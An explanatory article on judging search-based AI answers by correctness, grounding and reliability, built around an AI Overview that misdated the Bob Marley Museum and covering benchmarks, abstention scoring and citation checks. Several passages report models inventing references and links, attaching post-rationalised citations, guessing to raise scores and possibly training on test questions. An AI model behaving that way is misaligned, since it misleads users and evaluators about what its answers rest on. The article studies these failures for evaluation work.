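# Correctness, grounding and reliability as separate measures of an AI answer

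## What is judged in an AI answer, and why one score is not enough

A search-based AI answer is a language model's reply to a question, written after a search for relevant documents and usually linking to some of them as evidence. Examples include Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that have appeared at the top of many of its search results since 2024, and the replies of chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude when they search the web. An evaluator can ask whether such an answer is true (correctness), whether the evidence offered for it is good (grounding), and whether the system produced it by a method that usually works (reliability). An answer can have one of these qualities without another, as when a true answer has useless links or a false one is well sourced.

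Asked when Bob Marley's home became a museum, Google's AI Overview wrongly gave the year 1987. The museum opened on 11 May 1986, and Jamaica's Daily Gleaner reported the opening a day later. The Star's *How accurate are Google’s AI overviews?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, examines the three pages the overview linked to. A Facebook post by Marley's daughter Cedella had photographs from a visit but no opening date. A travel blog, Adventures From Elle, was inexact about the opening. The Wikipedia page on the museum gave both 1986 and 1987. A reader who opened all three links would still not have known which year was right.

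### How a search-based answer is made

The system first turns the question into search queries. Google's models write several at once, and Google calls this query fan-out in its guide for website owners. For example, a user who asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds may set off searches for the best herbicides and for ways to remove weeds without chemicals. The system then searches for documents and passes them to the model before or while it writes, a step called retrieval. For AI Overviews, the core ranking systems of Google Search handle retrieval. The combination of search and writing is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

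Web pages are long, and only parts of them matter to an answer. Anthropic's *Web search tool*, the developer documentation for search in Claude, describes two ways to handle search results. In the basic version, every result goes into the model's context window (the text it can take into account at one time), whether or not it is relevant. In newer versions, the model writes and runs a small program that filters the results before they enter the context window. The model can search more than once, typically one to three times for a single fact and ten or more times for a comparison. Each citation in the final answer includes the page's address, its title and up to 150 characters of the cited text.

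In a worked example from the documentation, the model searches for Claude Shannon's date of birth, finds a Wikipedia page, and writes that he was born on April 30, 1916, in Petoskey, Michigan. The quoted passage, cut off at its length limit, includes the date but not the town. The rest of the page may well name Petoskey, but a reader who relies only on the quoted words has no evidence for it.

An AI system may find the sources it cites before, during or after writing an answer. Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025) point out in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, a survey of 134 papers, that standard RAG produces no references unless a developer adds a mechanism for them. Of the surveyed designs that use outside documents, 58% retrieve evidence before the model writes, and 18% look for sources afterwards. According to Google's *AI features and your website*, the models behind AI Overviews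 identify more supporting pages while they generate the response. A link under an overview may therefore be a page the model worked from, or one found to match what it was already writing.

The model also draws on what it learned in training, which no link shows. Anthropic has Claude search for things that change, such as prices and news, and answer directly on established facts. A question about the year a museum opened in the 1980s could be treated either way. Even when the model searches, it can still use what it learned in training. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) sorted the claims in chat replies by the source of their support, and found a mixture of cited evidence, search results that the reply never cited, and trained-in knowledge. ChatGPT's claims scored 3.47 for factuality when the adjacent citation supported them, 3.35 when another cited page did,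 and 3.33 when only an uncited search result did. Claims with no support in any of these places were less factual. The placement of the link made little difference to whether a claim was true, but it matters a good deal to someone trying to check it.

### The answer, the evidence and the method

An answer is correct if its reply to the question is true, which evaluators establish with an answer key or by independent checking. An answer key is the set of reference answers that a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions, treats as true. The reference answer to the museum question is 1986. Keys contain mistakes, so a match is good evidence that an answer is true, but not proof. When there are thousands of questions, evaluators usually leave the matching to an AI grader, a language model that scores another model's answers.

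Evaluators need to split longer answers into atomic claims, the smallest statements that someone can check alone. "The museum opened in 1986, five years after Marley's death" contains two such claims, only one of which answers the question. Evaluators differ in how many claims they judge. *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) reports that the startup Oumi judged the correctness of AI Overviews only on the question asked, but checked every claim for support. This difference helps explain why more than half of the correct overviews failed on support.

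Grounding is a property of the evidence and has two parts. A source gives *support* if, read on its own, it states or implies the claim the answer cites it for. *Source quality* is how much the source deserves belief on that claim, given who wrote it, how they know, when they wrote it, and whether it is independent of the other sources. A blog post stating that the museum opened in 1987 would fully support the overview's answer but be a poor reason to believe it. The Gleaner's report from the day after the opening is a good source that supports 1986, but it gives no support for 1987.

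Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, a technical report on testing AI applications, explains that an answer can be correct but ungrounded, or grounded but incorrect. The first happens when the model supplies a true fact that its sources lack. In Commey's example, the question is who wrote *Romeo and Juliet*, the retrieved document is a biography of Shakespeare that mentions only *Hamlet*, and the model still answers "Shakespeare". The second happens when the source itself is wrong.

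Reliability is how dependably the system's method of reaching answers produces correct ones. Nobody can determine it from a single reply. An evaluator can inspect the reasoning or run the system many times. Reasoning is sound if the written steps are true and together justify the conclusion. Consistency means that the system gives the same answer when someone repeats or rewords the question. The Star notes that AI Overviews can give an accurate reply and then an inaccurate one within seconds. Consistency alone proves little, since a system that gave 1987 every time would be perfectly consistent whether or not that was correct. Calibration means that the system's stated confidence matches how often it is correct, so that, for example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct.

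Citation faithfulness depends partly on the evidence and partly on the method. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation faithful only if the system had retrieved the document and the document both supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. A post-rationalised citation, a source attached to an answer the model had already produced from memory, fails the causal condition even when the source supports the answer word for word.

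### The museum question in eight versions

The table below shows every combination, using variations on the museum case. All eight cases are invented, including the encyclopedia with the misprint and how the system works. "Correct" means that the overview gives 1986. "Grounded" means that the linked page supports the answer and is credible. "Reliable" means that the method gets nearly all questions about opening dates right.

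| Correct | Grounded | Reliable | Invented case | What it means for a user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 1986, with a link to the Gleaner's report; the system looks for news reports from the time | One click confirms the answer, and the next answer will probably hold up too |
| Yes | Yes | No | 1986, with the same link; the system copies the first year on whatever page ranks highest | This answer is safe after a click, but the next one may not be |
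| Yes | No | Yes | 1986, with a link to the Facebook post; the system has learned such dates well in training | The answer is true, but the link gives no way to tell |
| Yes | No | No | 1986, with a link to the Facebook post; the system picked one of Wikipedia's two years at random | A lucky guess that the user cannot distinguish from knowledge |
| No | Yes | Yes | 1987, with a link to a respected encyclopedia that has a misprint; the system normally compares good sources | Even a careful user goes wrong, unless they find a second, independent source |
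| No | Yes | No | 1987, with a link to the same encyclopedia; the system copies the first year it meets | The click gives false reassurance, and more errors will follow |
| No | No | Yes | 1987, with a link to the Facebook post; the system rarely slips on such dates | A good record misleads the user, and the useless link is the only warning |
| No | No | No | 1987, with a link to the Facebook post; the system guesses | Nothing here deserves trust, and opening the link would show as much |

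A score for correctness alone gives full marks to every answer in the top half of the table, including the lucky guess. A score for grounding alone passes four cases, two of them false. The two true answers that rely on the Facebook post look identical to the user, and it would take repeated trials to find out which system had produced which. The table's yes and no labels are also simplifications. For example, a Wikipedia page that gives both years supports 1987 in one place and undermines it in another. The real overview belongs in one of the bottom two rows, but a single wrong answer is not enough to determine which.

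### Lucky truths

Philosophers worried about right answers reached by luck long before search engines existed. On a traditional analysis, knowledge is justified true belief. Edmund Gettier's 1963 paper *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* gave two counterexamples. In the first, Smith and Jones are candidates for the same job. The company's president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket, so Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he also has ten coins in his pocket without knowing it. Gettier argued that Smith's belief is true and well supported but isn't knowledge, because the coins that make it true are his own, which he has never counted. In the second, Smith has good evidence for the false belief that Jones owns a Ford. He infers that either Jones owns a Ford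 or Brown is in Barcelona, which is true only because Brown happens to be in Barcelona.

Alvin Goldman argued in *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979) that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs, such as perception, memory or good reasoning, rather than guesswork or wishful thinking. Reliability in an AI system is much the same idea, and it raises a difficulty Goldman acknowledged, that the same process can be described broadly or narrowly. "Looking things up on the web" and "taking dates from Wikipedia pages about Jamaican museums" may both describe how the overview was produced, with quite different success rates. Goldman's condition also does not by itself solve Gettier's problem. Smith uses respectable methods, asking the company president and counting coins, but his belief is still true only by luck. An AI answer could likewise pass all three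 tests in the table and be true by accident.

### Who holds the answer key

The evaluator already knows that the correct year is 1986, but the user asks because they do not. Correctness is therefore the easiest quality for the evaluator to score and the one the user cannot observe. In the article that The Star reprinted, Manos Koukoumidis, Oumi's chief executive, asked, "Even when the answer is true, how can you know it is true?" Unless users look the matter up elsewhere, their only evidence is the answer's grounding, which they can check by following the links, and its reliability, which they can check by asking again.

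Users can sometimes catch a wrong answer from the sources shown with it. Stephen Punwasi, a data analyst in Toronto, asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died, and Google replied in its overview that there were no credible reports of his death. Punwasi noticed the problem because a Daily Mail headline about Hogan's death appeared just below. In another overview, Google denied any record of Yo-Yo Ma's induction into the Classical Music Hall of Fame but linked to the organisation's own website, which listed him. Anyone who opened that link could have corrected the answer. The three links given for the museum question would not have settled it. Google tells users in small print to double-check, but a user who opened those links would have found only some holiday photographs, a vague blog and two possible years.

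An accuracy figure does not show whether a particular answer is right. If a system is right nine times in ten on a test, the evaluator can identify the wrong answers, but a user with one answer on the screen has only the odds that it is right, and those odds apply only if the question resembles the ones in the test. This is the practical case for separate scores. Schreieder and colleagues similarly recommend that evaluators always measure correctness, along with whether sources support the text or whether the answer cites the right sources. They also observe that current practice often assesses these dimensions in isolation.

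### The same words in other senses

The survey counted 300 metrics in its 134 papers, and the terms are also inconsistent. "Faithfulness" is the most confusing. In RAGAS, an evaluation framework that Commey describes, it means the share of an answer's claims that the retrieved text supports, which is the same as support. Commey gives the example of an answer about the side effects of aspirin that makes four claims. The retrieved text supports three of them, so the answer scores 75%. The fourth claim, that aspirin helps to prevent heart attacks in some patients, is true but still lowers the score. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (2026) similarly uses the term "faithfulness gap" for cases where an answer is correct but its citations do not support it.

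*Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) argues that the share of supported claims captures only half of what "faithfulness" should mean, because a model can score well by stating very little. In its tests, the frontier model with the highest share of supported claims covered only 0.46 of the relevant facts. Interpretability research, which studies how models work inside, uses the word differently. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) summarises the usual definition there as an explanation that reflects the model's actual reasoning. Wallat and colleagues apply this sense to citations. A claim that a system is "90% faithful" could therefore refer to how well the source pages support its answers or to how well its explanations or citations reflect its reasoning, and testing these requires entirely different experiments.

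Definitions of "groundedness" differ mostly in what counts as support. Microsoft's *Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) evaluators (classic)* measure whether a response agrees with the context supplied to the model, whatever the quality of that context. *LaMDA*, the 2022 paper on Google's dialogue model of that name, measures the share of responses with claims about the world that "authoritative external sources" can support. An overview that gave 1987 because a blog post did would pass Microsoft's test but fail Google's, unless the blogger was an authority on Jamaican museums. *Groundedness in Retrieval-augmented Long-form Generation* (2024) measures groundedness in the retrieved documents and, separately, in the model's training data, so a sentence with no link may still count as grounded in the training data.

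*Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) most closely matches the division between support and source quality. It reports separate scores for overall groundedness, groundedness in credible sources, and groundedness in non-credible sources. Qwen Chat, one of the assistants tested, generally avoided non-credible sources. But in the responses that did include one, around 60% of the factual units rested on such sources, and a single groundedness score would have counted all of those units in the assistant's favour. Google uses "grounding" as another name for retrieval-augmented generation. In that sense, the museum overview was grounded as soon as the search ran, even though it gave the wrong year.

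## Checking whether the answer is correct

An answer key works for short factual questions because evaluators can write down the right answers in advance. A long answer can make dozens of claims that nobody predicted, so evaluators have to look up each one separately.

### Writing the questions and the key

SimpleQA, a test that OpenAI released in October 2024, has 4,326 short questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). OpenAI hired people to write the questions (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024, *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*). Each question had to have a single answer. "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet?" was not acceptable because "Chicago" and "the law firm Sidley & Austin" are both right. The writer had to ask "which city" or "which company" instead. The answer also had to stay the same over time, so a question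 about a character's partner in the TV series *Grey's Anatomy* had to name the season.

The writer linked to a web page that supported the answer. A second person then answered the question without seeing the first answer. OpenAI kept the question only if the two answers matched and the sources came from at least two different websites.

The questions also had to be hard. Writers saw four replies from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and could continue with a question only if at least one reply was wrong. A SimpleQA score is therefore a poor estimate of how often a model is right about ordinary things. GPT-4o scored 38%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 29%, even though its company's models weren't used to select the questions, which suggests that the questions are hard for models in general.

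An AI grader compares each reply with the answer key and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. For example, the key lists Wout Weghorst as the Dutch player who scored an open-play goal against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup. The grader marks both "Virgil van Dijk" and "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst" as incorrect, and "I don't know" as not attempted. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded replies and disagreed with the grader's mark on two.

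### What Google changed

Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), from Google DeepMind and Google Research, cut the test down to 1,000 questions in *SimpleQA Verified*. They objected that the original was repetitive and lopsided, and that some of its answers were wrong. The original had 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. The table shows how each step changed the size of the test and the F-score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The F-score combines the share of all questions a model gets right with the share it gets right of those it attempts.

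| Step | Questions left | F-score |
|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1% |
| Keep one question per source page | 3,095 | 54.3% |
| Remove near-duplicates | 2,664 | 54.4% |
| Remove questions whose source sites restrict use by AI companies | 1,855 | 55.0% |
| Balance topics and types of answer | 1,218 | 54.0% |
| Remove or correct questions with conflicting sources | 1,073 | 56.5% |
| Give numerical answers an acceptable range | 1,073 | 58.4% |
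| Drop questions that all the leading models got right | 1,000 | 55.6% |

Most of the cuts were unrelated to wrong answers. The team removed only 145 questions over conflicting sources, or 12% of the 1,218 left by then. That share is higher than OpenAI's estimate that about 3% of its own questions were faulty, but the two figures measure different things, since a reference answer can be correct even when a web page contradicts it.

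The way both teams looked for hard questions may also have made the problem worse. When Haas and colleagues chose between similar questions, they preferred ones that three leading models had all got wrong. But a good model will also appear to fail a question if its key is false. Suppose that 30 keys in 1,000 are false and a model knows half the answers. It will fail about 485 of the 970 questions with correct keys and appear to fail nearly all of the other 30. Keeping only the questions it fails would raise the share with false keys from 3% to nearly 6%.

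The acceptable ranges alone added almost two points to Gemini's score. Under the old rules, the grader rejected 8,333 as the number of UN Volunteers serving in 2019 because the answer key listed 8,282. The new key allows anything from 8,199 to 8,365, which seems fair. The range is harder to defend for a question about "the exact number" of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018, where an answer can now be off by about 105,000 and still count as correct.

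### Where current models stand

On average, models scored about the same on the two versions, because the cleaning made the test easier and the last step made it harder again. Scores have risen a lot since. Google DeepMind (2025) reported 54.5% accuracy on SimpleQA Verified for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 72.1% for its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, an undated page from the research organisation Epoch AI, lists 74% for that model, 47% for a model Anthropic released in February 2026, and 94% as the best score of any model.

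The test is meant for models working from memory, and Haas and colleagues advise against using it for anything else. They saw near-perfect performance with search switched on, so the test can no longer distinguish well between good and mediocre search-based systems.

When a model answers from memory, its score depends heavily on how often it guesses instead of declining to answer. Epoch AI's page on how it runs the test, *SimpleQA Verified*, reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the questions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64%, against 2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On 27 August 2026, Epoch began telling models "This is a guessing game, not a test" and that wrong answers would not be penalized. The average refusal rate fell from 15% to under 1%, and Epoch retired its old scores. The new instructions are a sensible way to measure how much a model knows, but the results no longer show whether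 it would have declined questions it couldn't answer.

### How to score "I don't know"

If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, a model should always guess. OpenAI and Google instead use the F-score, the harmonic mean of the two shares. With *c* correct answers, *i* incorrect ones and *n* questions not attempted, it is

F = 2c / (2c + 2i + n).

This score can still hide large differences in how often models give wrong answers. In Haas and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4 scored 28.3% and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 28.2%. Opus 4 left 64% of the questions unanswered and got about 16% wrong, while Flash answered nearly everything and got about 69% wrong. Anyone who acts on a model's answers would much rather use Opus 4.

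The F-score also rewards guessing. Wei and colleagues point out that guessing improves the expected score when the model is at least 50% sure, but the formula implies a lower threshold. Answering one more question adds 1 to the denominator, and a correct answer adds 2 to the numerator. A guess therefore raises the expected score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current F-score. For a model with an F-score of 28%, that means any chance above 14%.

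Wei and colleagues suggest a fix that gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for no attempt, and minus *p* for a wrong answer. A guess with probability *q* of being right then earns *q* − *p*(1 − *q*) on average, which is positive only if *q* is above *p*/(1 + *p*). If an evaluator wants a model to answer only when it is at least 80% sure, the penalty should be 0.8/0.2, or 4 points. If the model is 60% sure when the Marley museum opened, the expected score for answering is 0.6 − 4 × 0.4 = −1 point, so it should say it doesn't know. At 90%, the expected score is +0.5, so it should answer. The right penalty depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, so it should be higher for a medical service than for a pub quiz.

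A penalty changes a model's behaviour only if it is included in the instructions. The model's confidence must also roughly match its accuracy. Wei and colleagues prompted models to give their confidence and found that it was consistently too high. A model that gives 80% confidence but is right 60% of the time will answer when it shouldn't, and lose an average of one point each time.

Graders also need a rule for replies that give several possible answers. OpenAI's grader marks them incorrect. Google's revised instructions classify them as not attempted unless the reply settles on one answer. If wrong answers are penalized, Google's rule makes listing every possibility safer than picking the wrong one.

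All three counts are worth publishing even when the score penalizes wrong answers. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, runs a knowledge test called AA-Omniscience whose index deducts points for wrong answers. It attributes Claude Fable 5's score to a high share of correct answers rather than a low rate of hallucination. A more cautious model could reach the same index with fewer correct answers and fewer wrong ones.

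### Answers that change or are in dispute

Benchmark writers mostly avoid questions whose answers change. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), which describes another factual test, limits its memory questions to those that ask about fixed facts or include a date, such as who was US president in 1995. OpenAI was stricter and didn't let its writers add "as of 2023", which it considered contrived.

These rules keep the answer key valid for longer, but they exclude the questions for which people most need a search engine. Google's denial that Hulk Hogan had died would have counted as correct under any key written before his death. To test a live product on such questions, an evaluator has to date every entry in the key, recheck it before each run, and record the time of each reply.

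Disputed answers need more judgement. Wei and colleagues found a faulty question in SimpleQA about when Richard Nixon retired from the US Naval Reserve, for which history.com and Wikipedia give different dates. Another asked when John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce was on show at the Pacific National Exhibition, and it was there in both 2014 and 2015. The answer key for the Lennon question should list both years. Nixon retired only once, so someone has to look for a better source than either website. If there isn't one, the evaluator can drop the question or give credit only to replies that mention the disagreement.

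Haas and colleagues removed questions whose sources pointed to more than one answer. The same rule might have excluded the museum question, even though the Gleaner's report settles it. A test that leaves out every question on which web pages disagree won't show whether a system can work out which page is right, which Google's overview failed to do.

### When the key is wrong

OpenAI's 3% estimate comes from having a third person answer 1,000 of the questions. The AI grader marked 56 of those answers wrong. On inspection, 15 were the grader's mistakes, 13 were the third person's, and 28 came from problems with the questions, such as ambiguous wording or contradictory sources. The true rate could well be higher, because this check finds a wrong reference answer only if the third person gives a different one. Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the 4,326 questions, and three people can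 copy the same mistake from it.

A 3% error rate in the answer key hardly matters when models score 40%, but it matters a great deal when they score close to 100%. Suppose the key is wrong on 30 of 1,000 questions. A perfect system disagrees with the key on all 30 and scores 97%. A system that is right 98% of the time scores 0.98 × 97%, or about 95%. About 50 of its answers are marked wrong, but only about 20 of those are real mistakes, so an engineer who studies its failures will spend more than half the time on questions the system got right.

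Errors in the answer key can also rank systems in the wrong order. A second system might be right on 96% of the sound questions but repeat the key's false answer on all 30 of the others, perhaps because it relies on the same web pages. It would score 931 + 30 = 961 out of 1,000, or 96.1%, and beat the first system's 95.1%, even though only 93.1% of its answers would be true, against 98% for the first system. A score above 97% on such a key should make people suspicious, because a system can only reach it by agreeing with some of the errors.

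The ceiling is less sharp in practice because many of SimpleQA's faulty questions are ambiguous, and a perfect system will sometimes happen to pick the reading the answer key uses. The cleaned version should also have fewer errors, but even if only 1% of its keys were still wrong, they could account for 10 of the 60 questions that a model scoring 94% appears to miss.

Some answer keys are much worse. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI research agents, found that 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam conflicted with peer-reviewed literature (*About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*). Other faults come from how answers are matched to the key. Stanford University (2025) describes a benchmark where the correct answer was "$5" and the scoring system rejected "5 dollars" and "$5.00".

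An evaluator who finds an error in the answer key should correct it, grade every system again and publish the result as a new version of the test. Revising one benchmark moved DeepSeek-R1 from the third-lowest score to the second-highest, according to *Fantastic Bugs* (2025). The evaluator should also check a random sample of the answers marked correct, as well as the failures that draw complaints. Rechecking failures alone can only raise scores, and it misses cases where a system's answer matched a wrong key.

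### Long answers

Nobody can write a complete key for a reply of several paragraphs. Evaluators instead split it into atomic claims, rewrite each one so that it makes sense alone, and check each against outside evidence rather than the answer's own citations. The score is then

share of true claims = true claims / all claims.

Rewriting sentences so that each can be checked on its own is tricky, because the wording can change the score. Suppose an overview says, "The museum opened in 1987. Marley had died five years earlier." The second sentence depends on the first, so an evaluator has to rewrite it. "Bob Marley died in 1982" is false, because he died in 1981. "Bob Marley died five years before the museum opened" is true, because it opened in 1986. The overview's first sentence is false either way, so the overview scores zero out of two with the first rewrite and one out of two with the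 second.

Models that do this work also make mistakes. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) includes a prompt for turning a question and its answer into a single claim. One of the prompt's examples is "James VI and I confess protestantism", which treats one king, James VI and I, as two people.

Sewon Min and colleagues made this kind of scoring popular in 2023 with FActScore, which splits biographies written by language models into claims and checks them against Wikipedia. A true claim that Wikipedia lacks counts against the model. In 2024 Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind had a language model rewrite each claim to stand alone, discard claims irrelevant to the question, and check the rest with Google searches. The older method is still in use. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval*, from March 2026, tests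 fact-checkers on claims that FActScore had labelled.

Some claims will remain unresolved whatever the evidence, and counting them all as false may understate the system's accuracy. If 14 of 20 claims are true, 2 are false and 4 are unresolved, the accuracy is between 70% and 90%.

As with the share of supported claims, a system can raise this score by saying less. An answer with 16 true claims out of 20 scores 80%. If the system keeps only the three safest claims, the answer scores 100% but tells the user almost nothing. Jerry Wei and colleagues counter this by choosing *K*, the number of true claims a reader would want. They divide the number of true claims in the answer by *K*, cap the result at 100%, and take the harmonic mean of the two shares. With *K* at 20, the long answer scores 80% on both shares and overall. The short answer scores 100% and 15%, which gives 26% overall.

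Padding can still raise the score. Ten more true but trivial claims would lift the long answer from 80% to 87% on the simple share, and to 93% on the combined score. All claims also count equally, so an overview can give the wrong opening year, add nine true claims about reggae, and score 90%. It makes sense to grade the answer to the actual question separately and report that grade first.

### What the score leaves out

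A correctness score doesn't show where an answer came from, and the model may have learned it from the test itself. Epoch suspects that Qwen3-Max-Instruct, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, is contaminated on SimpleQA Verified, meaning that its training data included the questions or their answers. If so, its score is weak evidence of how well it answers other questions.

The score does not necessarily carry over to questions without an answer key. SimpleQA covers short questions with a single, verifiable answer, and Wei and colleagues leave open whether models that do well on them also write accurate long replies. Much of what people ask has no single, verifiable answer, such as whether the Marley museum is worth a morning with small children.

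## Checking whether the cited sources say what the answer says

To check support, an evaluator has to ignore what they know about the subject and look only at the cited pages. The steps, in fixed order, are to confirm that each source exists and opens, save its text, split the answer into atomic claims, pair each claim with its citations, and label each claim as supported, partly supported, contradicted or not mentioned.

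### Whether the source exists

Some dead links lead to pages that have disappeared, and others to pages that never existed. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) separates the two using the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. It calls a dead address stale if the archive has a copy and hallucinated if it has none. The main comparison covered ten systems, including two deep research agents, which search many times and write a long report with citations. Depending on the system, 5–18% of the addresses failed to open and 3–13% had no archived copy.

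Gemini 2.5 Pro's deep research mode did worst on both counts. Ten percent of the links from OpenAI's deep research agent were dead, but about two-thirds of those had once led to real pages, which suggests that its search index was out of date. None of GPT-4.1's dead links had an archived copy, so the model probably made them up.

Rao and colleagues call their figures for hallucinated links lower bounds, which seems too confident because the archive is incomplete and any real page it missed counts as hallucinated. They were right to leave out pages that block automated visitors, nearly all of which turned out to be live. Many of these pages belong to academic publishers, and a carelessly written script would mark them as dead.

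Dead links are also fairly easy to fix. When Rao and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 a tool for checking its own links, the share that failed fell from 16% to 0.6%. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, used the same tool but kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged.

A working link can also lead to the wrong page. In February 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and URL. According to the Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, the tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly, with error rates from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. Of Grok 3's 200 replies, 154 cited URLs that led to error pages. DeepSeek credited the wrong source 115 times, and other tools sometimes linked to copies on Yahoo News or AOL. The articles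 weren't obscure, since an ordinary Google search for each excerpt returned the original in the top three results. However, few people use a chatbot to identify quotations, and the team ran each excerpt only once per tool.

If a reference has no link, an evaluator has to search for it by title or catalogue number. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* tested the default version of ChatGPT-5 on questions based on the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons' clinical guidelines. The model invented 195 of its 2,736 references, or 7.1%. More than half of the references had a mistake or omission in at least one of seven details, such as the authors, the year or the page numbers. Only 8% of the queries produced a list with no mistakes. An evaluator should count invented references separately from those with wrong or missing details, because a reader can usually still find a real paper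 when the page number is wrong.

Some models invent references far more often than others. *Trust, truth and transparency* examined surgical information from nine AI models and found no invented references from five of them, including ChatGPT-5 Think and Grok 4, but a rate of 34% for Grok 3. Correct answers can also come with invented or misrepresented references. In *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, GPT-5 beat the average score of senior residents on an orthopaedic exam but invented or misrepresented a third of its references, in right and wrong answers alike.

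A real source may not support the claim it is cited for. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) checked 4,649 citations that GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4 made to real biomedical sources. Of these, 37% fully supported the claim, 47% supported part of it, and 16% pointed to the wrong paper.

### Saving the text and pairing the claims

The evaluator should save each cited page on the day the system gives its answer, because someone may edit the page later. Saving the text that the search tool passed to the model is even better, because the model may have received only an excerpt, or nothing from a paywalled article that the evaluator can read. Usually only the developer can save this text.

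An evaluator who can't open a page should record the result as "could not check", since the page may support the claim. In *DeepTRACE*, an audit of search engines and research agents, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) could not read the pages at about 15% of the addresses and left them out of the calculations that needed the text. Other evaluators should do the same and publish the share they left out.

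The evaluator splits the answer into claims, as for correctness, but also has to decide which claims each link is meant to support. A link at the end of a paragraph could cover the last sentence or the whole paragraph. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) counted only the links inside a sentence as evidence for it. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) applied a link at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. An evaluator using the first rule can miss intended support, while one using the second can fault a source for not supporting sentences it was never meant to cover.

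The museum question illustrates the four labels. Suppose an overview claims that the museum opened in May 1987. A blog post that gives May 1987 supports the claim, and one that gives only the year partly supports it. The Gleaner's report from May 1986 contradicts it. Cedella Marley's Facebook post doesn't mention an opening date.

Onweller and colleagues give contradicted, missing and uncertain claims the same score of zero. Separating them is more useful, because a claim the source doesn't mention may well be true, whereas a contradiction means either the answer or the source is wrong. *Where did you get that?* (2025) has annotators record contradictions separately from the level of support, since a passage can support one part of a sentence and contradict another.

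The meaning of "fully supported" varies too. The grading instructions in *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (2026) allow full marks when the source supports "most" of the information in a statement. Under such a rule, an otherwise accurate sentence with a wrong date could still get full marks.

### The "according to" test

The usual standard for support is stricter. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, call a statement "attributable to identified sources", or AIS, if it meets four conditions:

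1. The system provides specific parts of its sources along with the statement.
2. A reader can understand the statement in its context.
3. The reader can restate its meaning as a sentence that makes sense alone.
4. An ordinary listener would agree with the sentence "According to the source, ...", completed with that restatement.

In one example, a user asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and the system replies that he was 25. "He was 25 years old" is too vague to check, so the evaluator restates it as "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album *Wonderwall Music* was released". The source doesn't mention his age, but it gives his date of birth, 25 February 1943, and the album's release date, November 1968. Subtraction gives 25, so the statement passes.

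Some inferences are harder to judge. In an example from Rashkin and colleagues, a source lists the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and an answer says that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the reader has to know already that those three films make up the trilogy.

The annotators first read the answer without the source and decided whether they understood it, because with the source they might have filled in gaps in the answer without noticing. They then read the source and passed the answer only if the source supported all of its information. Misleading wording, missing context or a slightly changed detail was enough to fail it. Five annotators judged each example, and the majority decided.

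### Citation recall and precision

Liu and colleagues turned this test into two scores. Citation recall measures how many of the claims have adequate citations, and citation precision measures how many of the citations are any use:

citation recall = claims that their citations fully support / claims that need a citation

citation precision = citations that support their claim / all citations.

A citation that supports only part of a claim counts towards precision if the claim's citations together fully support it and none does so alone. An evaluator needs to measure both recall and precision because a system could achieve high recall by indiscriminately attaching a huge number of pages to every claim, which would make its precision very low.

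The table shows an invented answer to the museum question, with five claims, six citations and five invented pages. An empty cell means the answer doesn't cite the page for that claim and the page doesn't support it.

| Claim | A: travel blog | B: biography | C: history of the house | D: opening hours | E: tour company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The museum opened in 1987 | Cited; gives 1987 | | | | |
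| 2. It opened six years after Marley died | Cited; gives only the opening year | Cited; gives only the year of death, 1981 | | | |
| 3. Marley was a reggae musician | | Not cited, but supports it | | | |
| 4. The house had been a recording studio | | | Cited; supports it, but only far down the page | | |
| 5. Tours last an hour | | | | Cited; no mention of length | Cited; gives 75 minutes |

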